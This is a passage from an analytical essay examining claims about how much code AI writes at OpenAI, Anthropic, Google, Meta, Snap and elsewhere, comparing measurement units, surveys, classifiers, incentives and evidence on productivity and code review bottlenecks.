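Altman's phrase corresponds to the 95%. If the seven occasional users only asked Codex questions and typed all their code themselves, the 95% would stay the same, but the AI share would fall to 60%.

The gap between 67% and 34% matters for interpreting Brockman's sentence. Codex writes only a fifth of the code for most of the engineers, but the two heavy users produce so much that they raise the whole team's share. "80% of your code" sounds like it describes one programmer's work, but if it means 80% of the company's code, a few people can dominate the total.

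Altman's and Brockman's claims can both be true because Altman was describing code written by people who use Codex, while Brockman was describing code written by AI. If Brockman's 20% applied to OpenAI at the beginning of December, AI was writing a fifth of the code there two months after Altman said that Codex users were writing almost all of it.

Some employees have spoken only about their own code. In January 2026, one OpenAI staff member said AI wrote 100% of theirs, as Boris Cherny did at Anthropic. Drew Johnston, an economist who joined OpenAI that month, said at a company event in July that he hadn't written any code by hand in the past couple of months, according to OpenAI's transcript (2026). There is little reason to doubt either OpenAI employee, but the two heavy users in the example could say the same even though people wrote a third of their team's code.

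### What OpenAI's economists measured

OpenAI has published detailed figures on how its staff use Codex. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's workers with business account users at other organisations and with personal account users. It uses records of Codex and ChatGPT activity up to 11 June 2026. Automated classifiers sorted the requests by type so that the researchers didn't have to read them.

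One of their measures is the share of people using either product in the previous 28 days who used Codex at least once. It was 17.3% for business accounts and less than 1% for personal ones. Johnston put the figure for OpenAI's own workers at more than 95% at the July event. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* puts it at nearly 98%, up from roughly 40% in August 2025. A single request in four weeks is enough to count, and the figure covers lawyers, recruiters and communications staff, many of whom have no code to write.

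Their other main measure is a share of output tokens, the text that the models generate. Codex produced 99.8% of these tokens at OpenAI, 63.3% in business accounts and 16.5% in personal accounts. The denominator includes only the output of Codex and ChatGPT, not code that people type, so the 99.8% isn't an AI share of code. For example, an engineer who types half of their code, gets the other half from Codex and never uses ChatGPT has a Codex share of 100%.

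Some of the output isn't code either. Johnston and colleagues found that OpenAI's workers also use Codex for research, planning, recruiting and sales. Even in software work, people often ask it to explain existing code, check changes or set up systems.

The paper also shows how much a few heavy users can raise a total. The average engineer with a business account got 26.8% of their output tokens from Codex, but Codex produced 88.3% of all the tokens these engineers generated. Many of them didn't use it at all, and those who did generated far more text. Use also varies widely among OpenAI's own staff. On 11 June the median employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours, while employees at the 99th percentile recently averaged about 71 hours a day by running several agents at once.

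The Next Web fairly objects that every number comes from the company that sells Codex. The paper does address whether OpenAI encourages its employees to use the tool, although The Next Web says it doesn't. Johnston and colleagues describe unlimited use, training sessions and a company-wide effort to adopt Codex, and they warn that OpenAI isn't a typical organisation.

### Did OpenAI's code switch in December?

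These figures show roughly when OpenAI's staff moved to agents, though none gives the share of its code written by AI. That timing makes it possible to test whether the share could have gone from 20% to 80% in a single month.

Some of the timing fits. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), a post accompanying the economists' paper, reports that the average engineer had moved most of their use of the company's products to Codex by December 2025. But according to Johnston and colleagues, that share passed 90% only by March. Researchers, who write a good deal of code at an AI company, seem to have moved later. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the median researcher was using coding agents "only in modest amounts" at the start of the year.

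Growth in token output also suggests that the rise from 20% to 80% probably spread over the winter and spring rather than being complete by New Year. If people write as much code themselves as before, that rise requires sixteen times as much AI code. The median engineer at OpenAI generated 27 times as many tokens in June as in November, and the median researcher 56 times as many, but that growth took seven months. However, tokens are a poor guide to lines of code, and a few heavy users could have pushed up the company's total earlier.

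Brockman's story about the overnight optimisation supports this. The engineer in it had got no value from GPT-5 or the next three versions, and Brockman referred to GPT-5.4 as the current one, so the engineer probably switched after December.

The numbers fit even less well as the experience of a typical programmer. In Stack Overflow's April survey only 37% used agents at work every day, and as late as June the average engineer with a business account at OpenAI still got about three quarters of their output tokens from ChatGPT. (Some of those engineers may have been using another company's agent, which OpenAI's records don't show.)

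Brockman's 20% and 80% fit enthusiasts very well, however. Andrej Karpathy, whom Sequoia Capital lists as a guest at the same event, had described a move to agents in December that matches those figures almost exactly. Many of the founders in the room had probably made a similar switch.

Brockman was most likely using round numbers to say that programmers who tried agents had gone from using them for a small part of their work before December to using them for most of it afterwards. This would explain why he applied the same two numbers to tasks in one interview and to code in another, and why he followed them both times with a remark about how people work. It also makes the sentence a sensible answer to Lin's question, because founders deciding what to build need to know that programmers now rely on agents, and whether the share is 70% or 90% makes little difference to them.

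OpenAI's share could well have been 80% or higher when Brockman spoke, so the headline could still be roughly correct. OpenAI's engineers were using agents heavily by April, and in June Anthropic put Claude's share of its own merged code at more than 80%. But Brockman's sentence is very weak evidence for such a share, and it doesn't specify whether the share would count lines or changes, or whether it would cover only merged code or everything drafted.

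### Later figures from OpenAI

OpenAI has since published more measurements, but apparently not the share of its code written by AI, as of early December 2026. *Research acceleration* gives the most detailed measurements. By mid-August, the median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices. The research organisation as a whole was getting 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent activity for every workday of human labour.

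Agents accounted for 3.1 of every 4.1 workdays, which works out to 76%. That is close to 80%, but it is a share of hours, not code. An agent that spends an hour watching a training run adds an hour to the total and may add nothing to the codebase.

In the same post, OpenAI says the amount of code its research teams generate is "relatively easy to gather, but hard to interpret", because its relationship to research progress is uncertain. That count would supply only the denominator of an AI share. The post's wording also suggests that OpenAI hasn't settled whom to credit for the code. In one heading, it says researchers are "writing more code", which, like Altman's phrase, credits the people who use the agents.

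## Other companies' figures and outside estimates

OpenAI's 80% was probably never a measurement. Anthropic has published a measured figure, but its executives and staff first offered several looser ones. Between September 2025 and June 2026 they gave at least five, ranging from 70% to "pretty much 100%". The best-supported figure, more than 80%, is lower than some of the earlier ones.

### Anthropic's predictions and estimates

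In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that within three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". He added that within twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of the code. He didn't say whose code he meant. Ryan Greenblatt's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* charitably takes the prediction to be about Anthropic, since it would look much worse as a prediction about all professional programmers.

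That September, Amodei said Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. This is a wide range, since AI writes nine lines for each line from another source at 90%, but only about 2.3 at 70%.

A month later Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, interviewed Amodei, who said the 90% prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it works with. Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, and Amodei replied that it was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly". Headlines such as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* omit this qualification.

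Greenblatt's informed guess is that AI writes about half the lines merged across the company, which is consistent with AI writing 90% on a minority of teams. Suppose those teams account for 40 of every 100 lines the company merges. AI writes 36 of those 40, so the company reaches 50% if AI also writes 14 of the other 60, or about 23%.

In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, who had stopped writing code by hand, reported shipping 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. He said the AI-written share for the rest of the company was "pretty much 100%". But Nolan reports that an Anthropic spokesperson gave a company-wide range of 70% to 90% and said Claude Code had written about 90% of its own code. Cherny may have been generalising from colleagues who use the tool unusually heavily.

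### Anthropic's measured figure

In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic reports that AI's measured share of merged lines of code was more than 80% in May, up from low single digits before Claude Code's release in February 2025. In a footnote, Anthropic calls the figure conservative, partly because its attribution system has gaps.

Anthropic doesn't explain in the footnote how the system treats a draft that an engineer has edited, or how large the gaps are. It has published rules for edited lines in the analytics it sells with Claude Code, but it doesn't say whether it applies them to its own code. Even so, Anthropic names a unit in the footnote and specifies which code is included, which neither Google nor OpenAI has done for its headline percentage.

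In October 2025, Greenblatt argued that if Anthropic considered the share important, it should publish the number in an official document, such as a system card (the report that accompanies a new model), and specify how it was measured. The essay does much of that. In its August risk report, however, Anthropic went back to describing the share in words, saying that Claude writes a "large majority" of merged production code, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

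Journalists took different numbers from the June essay. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* used the measured share, while The Decoder put "over 90%" in its headline and 80% in the article. The higher number is the leaders' wider estimate, which includes scripts. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, a September figure that doesn't measure code.

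### Why 80% can follow 90% without a decline

Suppose a company's engineers and agents merge 1,000 lines of code in October and also produce 4,000 lines of useful scripts that are never merged. AI writes 500 of the merged lines and all of the scripts. By May it writes 800 of the merged lines, and nothing else has changed.

| Month | AI share of merged lines | AI share including scripts |
|---|---|---|
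| October | 500 ÷ 1,000 = 50% | 4,500 ÷ 5,000 = 90% |
| May | 800 ÷ 1,000 = 80% | 4,800 ÷ 5,000 = 96% |

Both shares rise, but anyone who hears the wider figure in October and the narrower one in May will think AI's share fell from 90% to 80%.

Something like this probably happened at Anthropic. If Greenblatt's estimate was about right, Claude's share of merged lines rose from roughly 50% to more than 80% in seven months. "More than 80%" is a minimum, so the true share could be 85% or 90%.

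That makes it hard to say whether Amodei's prediction came true. In October 2025, Greenblatt thought that reaching 90% would take nine to fifteen months from the prediction, or until sometime between December 2025 and June 2026. Anthropic's measurement comes from the fourteenth month after the prediction. By then, Claude may have written more than 90% of merged lines, or it may still have been several points short.

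### Meta's targets count people

Meta's targets for AI use differ across the company. The most widely quoted is for its creation organisation, which People Matters describes as responsible for core platforms such as Facebook, WhatsApp and Messenger. For the first half of 2026, the goal was for 65% of engineers to write more than 75% of their committed code using AI, according to Briefly's *Meta is pushing employees to use AI*, which quotes Business Insider.

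The 65% is the share of people who pass the 75% threshold. Neither figure is the share of code written by AI, which could be anywhere from about half to all of it under this target. Suppose 100 engineers each write the same amount of code. If 65 of them barely pass the threshold and the other 35 never use AI, the AI share is 0.65 × 75%, or just under 49%. If all 100 use AI for everything, it is 100%.

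| 100 engineers with equal output | Engineers past 75% | Target met? | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 just over 75%, 35 at 0% | 65 | Yes | 49% |
| All at 100% | 100 | Yes | 100% |
| All at exactly 75% | 0 | No | 75% |
| 64 at 100%, 36 at exactly 75% | 64 | No | 91% |

So an organisation where AI writes 91% of the code can miss the target while one where it writes 49% meets it.

The minimum is even lower if the engineers who avoid AI write more code than the others. If the 65 write 100 lines each and the 35 write 400 each, AI accounts for about 4,875 of 20,500 lines, or 24%, and the organisation still meets its target. The reverse is more likely with agents, because heavy users tend to produce more code.

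"Using AI" is also a loose rule for attribution, and could cover even code that an engineer typed after asking a chatbot for advice.

Other parts of Meta count differently. The Scalable Machine Learning organisation aimed for 50% to 80% "AI-assisted code" by February 2026, but one of its senior engineering managers wrote, "We are not tracking this via metrics." Another goal was for 80% of mid-level and senior engineers to adopt tools such as Meta's own DevMate, again a share of engineers rather than of code. These are all goals, so none of them shows how much of Meta's code AI writes.

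Garry Tan, who heads the startup investor Y Combinator, used a threshold for companies instead of engineers. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Tan said that AI tools had written at least 95% of the code at about a quarter of the firm's Winter 2025 startups. If every startup had the same amount of code, AI's overall share could be as low as 24%, if AI wrote 95% of the code at that quarter and none at the rest, or as high as 96%, if it wrote all of the code at that quarter and just under 95% at each of the rest.

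### Microsoft and Snap

According to Nolan's paraphrase, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella said in April 2025 that AI was generating about 30% of the company's code. He probably meant recent code, though this isn't clear from the paraphrase. Salesforce has given a similar figure.

Nolan uses both companies to show that AI writes much less code outside the leading AI labs. That may well be true, but Microsoft's 30% figure was nine months old when the article compared it with Cherny's 100%, and coding agents had spread rapidly in between. Google's figure in April 2025 was similar to Microsoft's, at "well over 30%". If Microsoft's share had then risen as fast as the share that Tran and colleagues measured at Google, about 3.6 points a month, it would have been around 63% by the time of the article. There is no evidence that Microsoft's share rose this fast, but the old figure is weak evidence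 against it.

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, announced on 15 April 2026 that it was cutting about 1,000 jobs. AI now generates more than 65% of its new code, according to the company update cited in TechRepublic's *Tech Layoffs Continue*. The percentage doesn't appear in *Organizational Changes at Snap* (Spiegel, 2026), the memo to staff that chief executive Evan Spiegel published the same day. He wrote there only that AI lets teams "reduce repetitive work" and that small squads had already used it to make progress on several projects.

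A week later Google announced its figure of 75%, also for the share of new code that was "AI-generated". That is ten points higher than Snap's figure, but the gap could come from a difference in units, since neither company has said which unit it uses. In the earlier example of a team that merged three changes in a day, AI's share was 68% by lines and 58% by characters.

### The figures side by side

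Quotation marks in the table show a speaker's or company's own words, and the rest are paraphrases.

| Who and when | Claim | What is counted | AI's part | Which code | Method public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Amodei), October 2025 | 90%, "on many teams" | Not stated | "Written" by AI models | Not stated | No |
| Anthropic (Cherny), January 2026 | 100% of own code | Not stated; example gives pull requests | Claude wrote all of it | One engineer's code | No |
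| Anthropic (spokesperson), January 2026 | 70% to 90% | Not stated | Not stated | Company-wide | No |
| Anthropic (essay), June 2026 | "more than 80%" | Lines | "Authored by Claude", according to an attribution system | Merged to production, including auto-generated code | In outline |
| Meta (creation organisation), target for first half of 2026 | 65% of engineers above 75% | Engineers past a threshold | Written "using AI" | Committed code | No |
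| Microsoft (Nadella), April 2025 | About 30% | Not stated | Generated by AI | Unclear | No |
| Snap, April 2026 | More than 65% | Not stated | Generated by AI | New code | No |
| Y Combinator (Tan), 2025 | A quarter of startups at 95% or more | Startups past a threshold | Written by AI tools | The startups' code | No |
| Google (Pichai), April 2026 | 75% | Not stated | "AI-generated", approved by engineers | "All new code" | No |
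| OpenAI (Brockman), April 2026 | "80% of your code" | Not stated | Written by agentic coding tools | "Your code" | No |

The percentages are hard to rank because the rows differ in scope and date. The highest covers one engineer's code, and a year-old remark about Microsoft is among the lowest. Only Anthropic's four rows allow much comparison over time, but only the June figure has a stated unit.

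### What surveys ask

In a survey, people at many employers answer the same question, which avoids some of these problems. Sonar, which sells software for checking code, surveyed 1,149 technology professionals who wrote code or managed developers. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that, on average, they estimated AI had "generated or significantly assisted" 42% of the code they committed or contributed in 2025. JetBrains' 2026 survey produced a similar figure, 47%, though the two surveys may not have used the same question.

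The words "or significantly assisted" let respondents give very different answers about the same code. For the earlier 400-line change, in which 240 of the agent's lines survived, one respondent could correctly report 60% as AI-generated, and another could correctly count all 400 lines as significantly assisted. Managers also have to estimate how colleagues wrote their code, usually without having watched them.

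An average of people's percentages can differ greatly from the AI share of their combined code, as with the ten Codex users. If one respondent reports 80% and another 4%, the average is 42%. But if the first merged 100 lines and the second 900, AI wrote only 12% of the code. If those amounts were reversed, it wrote 72%. A survey could correct for this by asking respondents how much code they produced, but few would know.

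Sonar's respondents were describing all of 2025, including months when completion was still the main tool, so their 42% also doesn't prove that the industry was far behind Google's 75%. The trend from Tran and colleagues puts Google itself at 42% in the summer of that year.

### Detecting AI code in public projects

Researchers can examine code on GitHub instead of relying on people's memories. For *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Daniotti and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in Python. A function is a named block of code that does one specific task.

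To train the classifier, the researchers collected 4,000 human-written functions. They took some at random from GitHub code that predated AI programming tools and added others from later years so that the classifier wouldn't simply learn to recognise old code. They also had language models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, write functions as AI examples. They then applied the classifier to public code and compared countries using the locations that programmers list on their profiles. According to the *Science* study that Nolan cites, about 29% of Python functions by programmers in the United States are AI-written, and the shares elsewhere are lower.

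This approach can find AI code that nobody has labelled, but the result depends on how often the classifier makes mistakes:

measured share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

To illustrate with invented error rates, suppose a classifier catches 90% of AI functions and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. A measured share of 29% then implies a true share of 28%. If newer models write differently and the classifier catches only 60% of their functions, the same 29% implies a true share of 44%. Code from a model as old as GPT-3.5 Turbo may not be a good guide to what agents produce now. Horikawa and colleagues found that a detector performed badly on code from Claude Code when it had not been trained on that agent.

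The paper also uses a different unit, the function. A three-line function and a 200-line function each count once, and code outside functions doesn't count. The first version appeared in June 2025, so the data probably predate most of the switch to agents. Given all these differences, the figures of 29% for American Python functions and 75% for Google's new code could both be right.

Searching for comments that credit an AI tool is simpler but misses much more. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) used this method to find 82,413 files on GitHub that may contain AI code. One search pattern, built on the word "by", found 21,503 files crediting ChatGPT and only 2,300 crediting Copilot. This doesn't mean programmers used ChatGPT nine times as much, because someone who pastes a whole function from a chatbot may note its source, while hardly anybody does so after accepting half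 a line from Copilot. The paper describes its count as a conservative estimate that captures only explicit credits. The count also can't give AI's share of code, because there is no total to compare it with.

Counts of agents' pull requests have similar gaps. Amplifying (2026) reports that in September 2025 Codex was opening 82,000 public pull requests a week and Claude Code 7,700, but that Claude Code has since overtaken it by about 2.7 to 1. Work done through Codex's command-line tool leaves no public mark, so part of Claude Code's lead could be due to Codex work that the counts miss.

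### Why none of this can check a company's figure

Neither Sonar's survey nor the classifier can test Google's claim about its new code. If AI had written only 50% of that code in April 2026, Sonar's respondents would have given practically the same answers, and the classifier would have flagged the same Python functions.

Google's main codebase is private, like those of most large companies, so public code comes mostly from other people. Without the editing logs, even a researcher who could read every merged line at Google could only judge by its style whether AI wrote the code.

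Outside studies can still show whether a high share is plausible. In two fifths of the SWE-chat sessions, agents wrote nearly all the committed code. A company whose developers all worked like the heaviest users could easily reach 80%, but the data can't show that any particular company has done so.

### Who gains from a high number

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all sell AI coding tools, and heavy use by their own engineers is good advertising. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, puts Claude Code's annual recurring revenue at $2.5 billion. The note treats the 80% share and the growth in engineers' output as the strongest internal validation of the business.

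PitchBook also changes the claim slightly. It writes that Anthropic merges more than 80% of its production code "through Claude", while Anthropic's essay says Claude authored that code. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge, so nearly all of the code could be said to go through Claude, whoever wrote it.

Snap has a different reason to report a high share. It doesn't sell coding tools, but it was cutting 16% of its full-time staff and had to persuade investors that the remaining employees could do the work. Irenic Capital Management, an activist investor, had publicly recommended about as many cuts, and Snap's shares rose roughly 8% on the news, according to The Next Web's *Snap cuts 1,000 jobs as Spiegel bets AI can do the work* (2026). Greenblatt points out that Amodei had an added incentive because he had made a public prediction and would have liked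 to see it come true.

A company with several defensible ways to calculate its share can quote the highest result without inventing a number. Anthropic deserves some credit for leading its essay with the measured 80% and putting the leaders' 90% figure in a footnote.

Employees can have their own reasons to push the number up. According to 2025 reports, Meta tracked its employees' AI use on dashboards and awarded badges for it. Briefly's *Meta is monitoring how much employees use AI* reports that the company in some cases measured staff against adoption targets. The Daily Star's *Meta tracks employee AI usage with 'games'* reports that the badges came from a voluntary game called Level Up, and that Microsoft was trying to link AI use to performance reviews.

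An engineer can easily reach a threshold like the creation organisation's without changing much. If 70 of an engineer's 100 lines are AI-written, 21 more from an agent bring the share above 75% (91 ÷ 121). A few extra tests, which might be useful, would be enough. The engineer could also dictate six small edits to the agent instead of typing them.

Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for how many lines they write, which removes one reason to pad the code but doesn't remove the pressure to use Claude. Greenblatt suspected that some of the company's AI share came from employees using Claude as much as possible, to learn what it could do and to test their own product. Those lines would still be AI-written, but the percentage would poorly predict the AI share at a company whose engineers choose tools only for convenience.

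### Audits and internal logs

No outside auditor appears to have checked any of the percentages in the table. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, came closest when it reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR had "significant issues" with how Anthropic interpreted a survey of its staff, including the sample size and the framing of the questions, and objected to how the company had summarised evidence. It found that the report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. The review didn't cover Claude's share of the code, so it gives no reason to think the 80% is wrong, but it shows that a company's internal evidence can look weaker when outsiders examine it.

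Anthropic has since said, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that it plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations access to internal systems and data. They would monitor measures such as how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. The share of merged code isn't one of these three headings, but the same access would presumably let the evaluators check it.

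Companies can measure their share of AI-written code more accurately than outsiders can, even though outsiders can't verify the figures and vendors have every reason to want high ones. Google's system records which tool produced each byte while the engineer is still editing, and Anthropic's can draw on both the merged code and the company's own records of Claude's work. Researchers without such logs have to rely on survey respondents' memories of a year of work or on classifiers that guess from style.

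A company with good records can also test how much its own rules affect its figure, as Tran and colleagues did with overlapping bytes. Researchers with only surveys or public code could not have run that test on Google.

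## What the percentage says about work and speed

Suppose an auditor confirmed that AI wrote 75% of Google's new code last quarter. Many people would conclude that AI now does three quarters of the engineering. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. AI wrote 75% of the new code.
2. Every line takes the same amount of work.
3. Writing code is practically the whole of an engineer's job.
4. Without AI, people would have written the same code themselves.

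If all four hold, each piece of software needs a quarter of the human work it used to, and the same staff can produce four times as much (1 ÷ 0.25). Google's mid-2025 figures are a reason to doubt this. The AI share was then above 30%, which by the same reasoning implies a gain of at least 43% (1 ÷ 0.7). But Pichai estimated 10%, according to 9to5Google's *Google issues company-wide AI coding guidance to software engineers*.

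### Easy lines and hard lines

The second premise is false for code that people write, and AI tends to write the easier lines. In *Balancing AI tensions*, Baolin and Harvey report on 1,110 written comments from Google engineers, collected in the third quarter of 2025 and analysed for DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery. The engineers valued AI most for producing quick drafts, particularly of boilerplate and other predictable code.

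In the earlier refund example, an agent wrote 300 lines, mostly tests, and an engineer wrote 100 lines of refund rules. Suppose the agent's lines would have taken three hours to write by hand, and the rules took five. The agent wrote 75% of the lines but replaced three of the eight hours of writing by hand, or 37.5%.

Agents increasingly write difficult code too. If Brockman's story about the overnight optimisation is accurate, the code the model wrote that night replaced a week of a team's work, which a line count would understate. So the bias towards easy lines was probably stronger in the years of code completion than it is now.

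### The rest of an engineer's week

Engineers also read code, discuss designs, review colleagues' changes, hunt for bugs and sit in meetings. Suppose writing code takes 30% of an engineer's time, or 12 hours of a 40-hour week, and AI removes three quarters of that. The engineer saves nine hours, so the same output takes 31 hours, 22.5% less than before. If the engineer spends the nine hours on more work of the same kind, output rises to 40 ÷ 31, or about 1.3 times its old level. In general:

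output multiple = 1 ÷ (1 − writing's share of time × fraction of writing time saved)

Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the other 28 hours of work would remain, so output would rise to only 1.43 times its previous level. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The time that the other parts of a process take limits the gain from speeding up one part.

Using AI also takes time. Baolin and Harvey sorted the engineers' comments into ten kinds of use, from writing code to learning, and found complaints about checking AI's output in all ten. "I spend more time babysitting the AI," one engineer wrote. They conclude that engineers often save time on writing but spend it on verification. The comments don't measure how many hours verification takes, and earlier survey questions may have prompted people to think about code generation.

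The table applies different assumptions to the same 40-hour week. AI's share of the code could be 75% in every row.

| Assumption | Hours needed for the old output | Output multiple |
|---|---|---|
| AI does 75% of all the work | 10 | 4.0 |
| AI removes 75% of the writing time | 31 | 1.29 |
| AI removes 37.5% of the writing time, because it writes the easy lines | 35.5 | 1.13 |
| The same, plus two hours of instructing and checking | 37.5 | 1.07 |
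| AI removes 75% of the writing time and half of 16 hours of testing and debugging | 23 | 1.74 |

If instructing and checking took more than four and a half hours in the fourth row, the engineer would be slower with AI than without it. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar slowdown in an earlier METR experiment, with data from February to June 2025, in which AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower at completing tasks.

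That result predates the switch to agents, and METR has had trouble repeating the measurement. It began a new experiment in August 2025, but more and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who declined presumably include the people who benefit most, so the experiment probably underestimates the gain. Task times also became unreliable when developers ran several agents at once. Becker and colleagues therefore consider the new data a poor guide to how much AI currently helps.

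### Work that leaves little or no code

The last row of the table shows the opposite case, where the AI share understates what AI does. An agent can run tests, read logs, trace a fault through unfamiliar code and try out several explanations. Little of this adds lines to the codebase. In a quarter of the recorded SWE-chat sessions, people wrote all the committed code but still used the agent for other things, such as looking for bugs.

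In an example from Anthropic's June 2026 essay, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, instead of the two to three days Anthropic says it would normally take. A fix like that may need only a line or two of code. If an engineer typed it, AI's share of the change would be zero, even though AI had done nearly all the work.

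Anthropic chose this example to show Claude at its best, but it also reports results across many sessions. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude judged the success, so the exact rate is uncertain, but a rise that large is hard to dismiss. If agents had already been writing most of the lines in those sessions, AI's share of the code would hardly have changed while engineers had far less to correct.

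The percentage of code written by AI can overstate or understate how much work AI does, depending on how a team uses agents. An engineer who has already decided what to write and has an agent type it will have a high AI share but save little time. An engineer who has an agent investigate failures all day may save much more time with a lower share.

### Code that nobody would have written

Premise four is false whenever AI reduces the effort a job takes enough to make it worth doing for the first time. Anthropic says this has happened with some clean-up work it had long postponed. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them.

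Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to fix these bugs for four years, so without Claude most of them would probably have stayed. The benefit is fewer errors rather than four years of saved labour, and its value might be more or less than four years' salary.

METR (2026) separated speed from value in a May survey of people who use AI in technical work. It defined value as what respondents, their teams or their leadership would find valuable. Suppose an engineer uses an agent to make a page that displays the results of one experiment. This takes an hour instead of the 40-hour week it would have taken by hand. The engineer has worked 40 times as fast on that page, but the page may be worth very little if the old method was to glance at a text file for five minutes.

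### Google's estimates of speed

Google's 10% estimate is for "engineering velocity", which 9to5Google explains as the amount of software work completed in a given period. With a 10% rise, work that used to fill a 40-hour week takes about 36.4 hours, a saving of 3.6 hours. In the example above, an AI that removed 30% of the 12 hours of writing would also save 3.6 hours. The match is partly luck, because 12 hours is an assumption and the AI share was somewhat above 30%. But it shows that a 30% share is compatible with a 10% gain when writing code is only part of the job.

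Tabachnyk and colleagues call FCML, Google's character-based AI share for code completion, a "proxy" for productivity and say that actual productivity changes are harder to measure. To measure productivity more directly, they studied engineers who started using Transform Code, the feature that makes small edits on request. About 36,000 adopted it during 2024, and about 18,000 had not done so by December. The researchers compared how each group's work changed over time, adjusting for differences such as role, seniority and programming language. Adopters submitted 17.5% more changes per month than they would otherwise have (95% confidence interval: 15.9% to 19.0%).

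The narrow interval makes the result look more certain than it is. Engineers chose when to adopt the tool, and some may have tried it just as they moved to a project with more coding. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes a long-standing difference between them less likely, but some engineers could still have changed projects in the month they adopted the tool. The effect was largest in the first two months, which Tabachnyk and colleagues suggest may be due to novelty.

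The 17.5% is harder to interpret because they also found no significant difference in the time engineers spent actively coding each change, adjusted for its size. If their changes stayed about as large as before, adopters must have spent more hours coding in total. They may have gained some of those hours from shorter searches for information outside the editor, but only 3.6% shorter. So the tool may have led people to code more, or made more small jobs seem worth doing, without making any one change quicker to write.

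Google's most impressive claim is about a single project. Pichai said agents and engineers had finished a complex migration six times faster than was possible a year earlier. Migrations suit agents unusually well because they involve many similar edits, and existing tests can catch many mistakes. A sixfold gain on one project could still mean only a modest gain for the company. If this kind of work takes four hours of an engineer's 40-hour week, doing it six times as fast saves three hours and 20 minutes, which raises total output by 9%.

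### When review becomes the bottleneck

A company can also write code faster and still finish little more software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies 718 companies using records from Jellyfish, which sells data on the work of engineering teams. The records cover the code people submitted and the projects they completed from January 2021 to March 2026. Companies adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare adopters with companies that had not yet adopted them.

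After companies adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Code completion and chat assistants raised them by only 12%, 9% and 5%, and of these only the increase in commits was statistically significant.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting closed "issues" and "epics" in Jira, a program that teams use to track tasks. An issue closes when a piece of work goes into use, and an epic closes when a whole project or feature is complete. Neither count rose significantly after companies adopted agents. The data rule out a gain larger than 12%, but not a smaller one. A flat count could hide real growth if each issue had become bigger, so Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue. They found no sign that issues had grown.

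They propose code review as the explanation. With agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Suppose a team's engineers used to submit 90 changes a week and its reviewers can handle 100. Agents raise submissions by 30%, to 117. Merged changes rise by only 11%, to 100, and 17 more join the queue every week. AI may write a very high share of the team's code, but the team can't merge changes any faster until it finds a quicker way to review them.

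Employment didn't fall noticeably either. Chen and Stratton rule out a decline of more than 2.9% in total staff after companies adopted agents. For engineers, their estimate is less precise, so they can rule out only declines of more than 13.8%. If AI were doing 75% of the engineering at a typical adopter, either output or staffing should have changed far more than this.

However, few companies in the data probably had a share of 75%. The figures average everyone at a company that adopted the tools, including engineers who never used them, and the records end only a few months after agents became much better. A company where every engineer works mainly through agents could have gained a good deal more. It could also have been held up more by human review, which Anthropic says in its essay became a new bottleneck once its engineers began to submit more code.

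### Code and research at Anthropic

Anthropic offers the best comparison between the AI share and other measures because it has published several. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds an outside estimate of how fast the company's models are improving.

| Measure | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's share of merged lines, May 2026 | More than 80% | Who wrote the text |
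| Merged code per engineer, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 | 8 times | Volume of code |
| Staff poll, March 2026 | About 4 times | People's estimates of their own output |
| Research and development that Claude "leads", August 2026 | 26% | How independently Claude works |
| METR's estimate, October 2026 | About 2 times | Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks |

If the four premises held at Anthropic, a share of 80% would imply a fivefold gain. The eightfold rise in code is larger, but Anthropic says it is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

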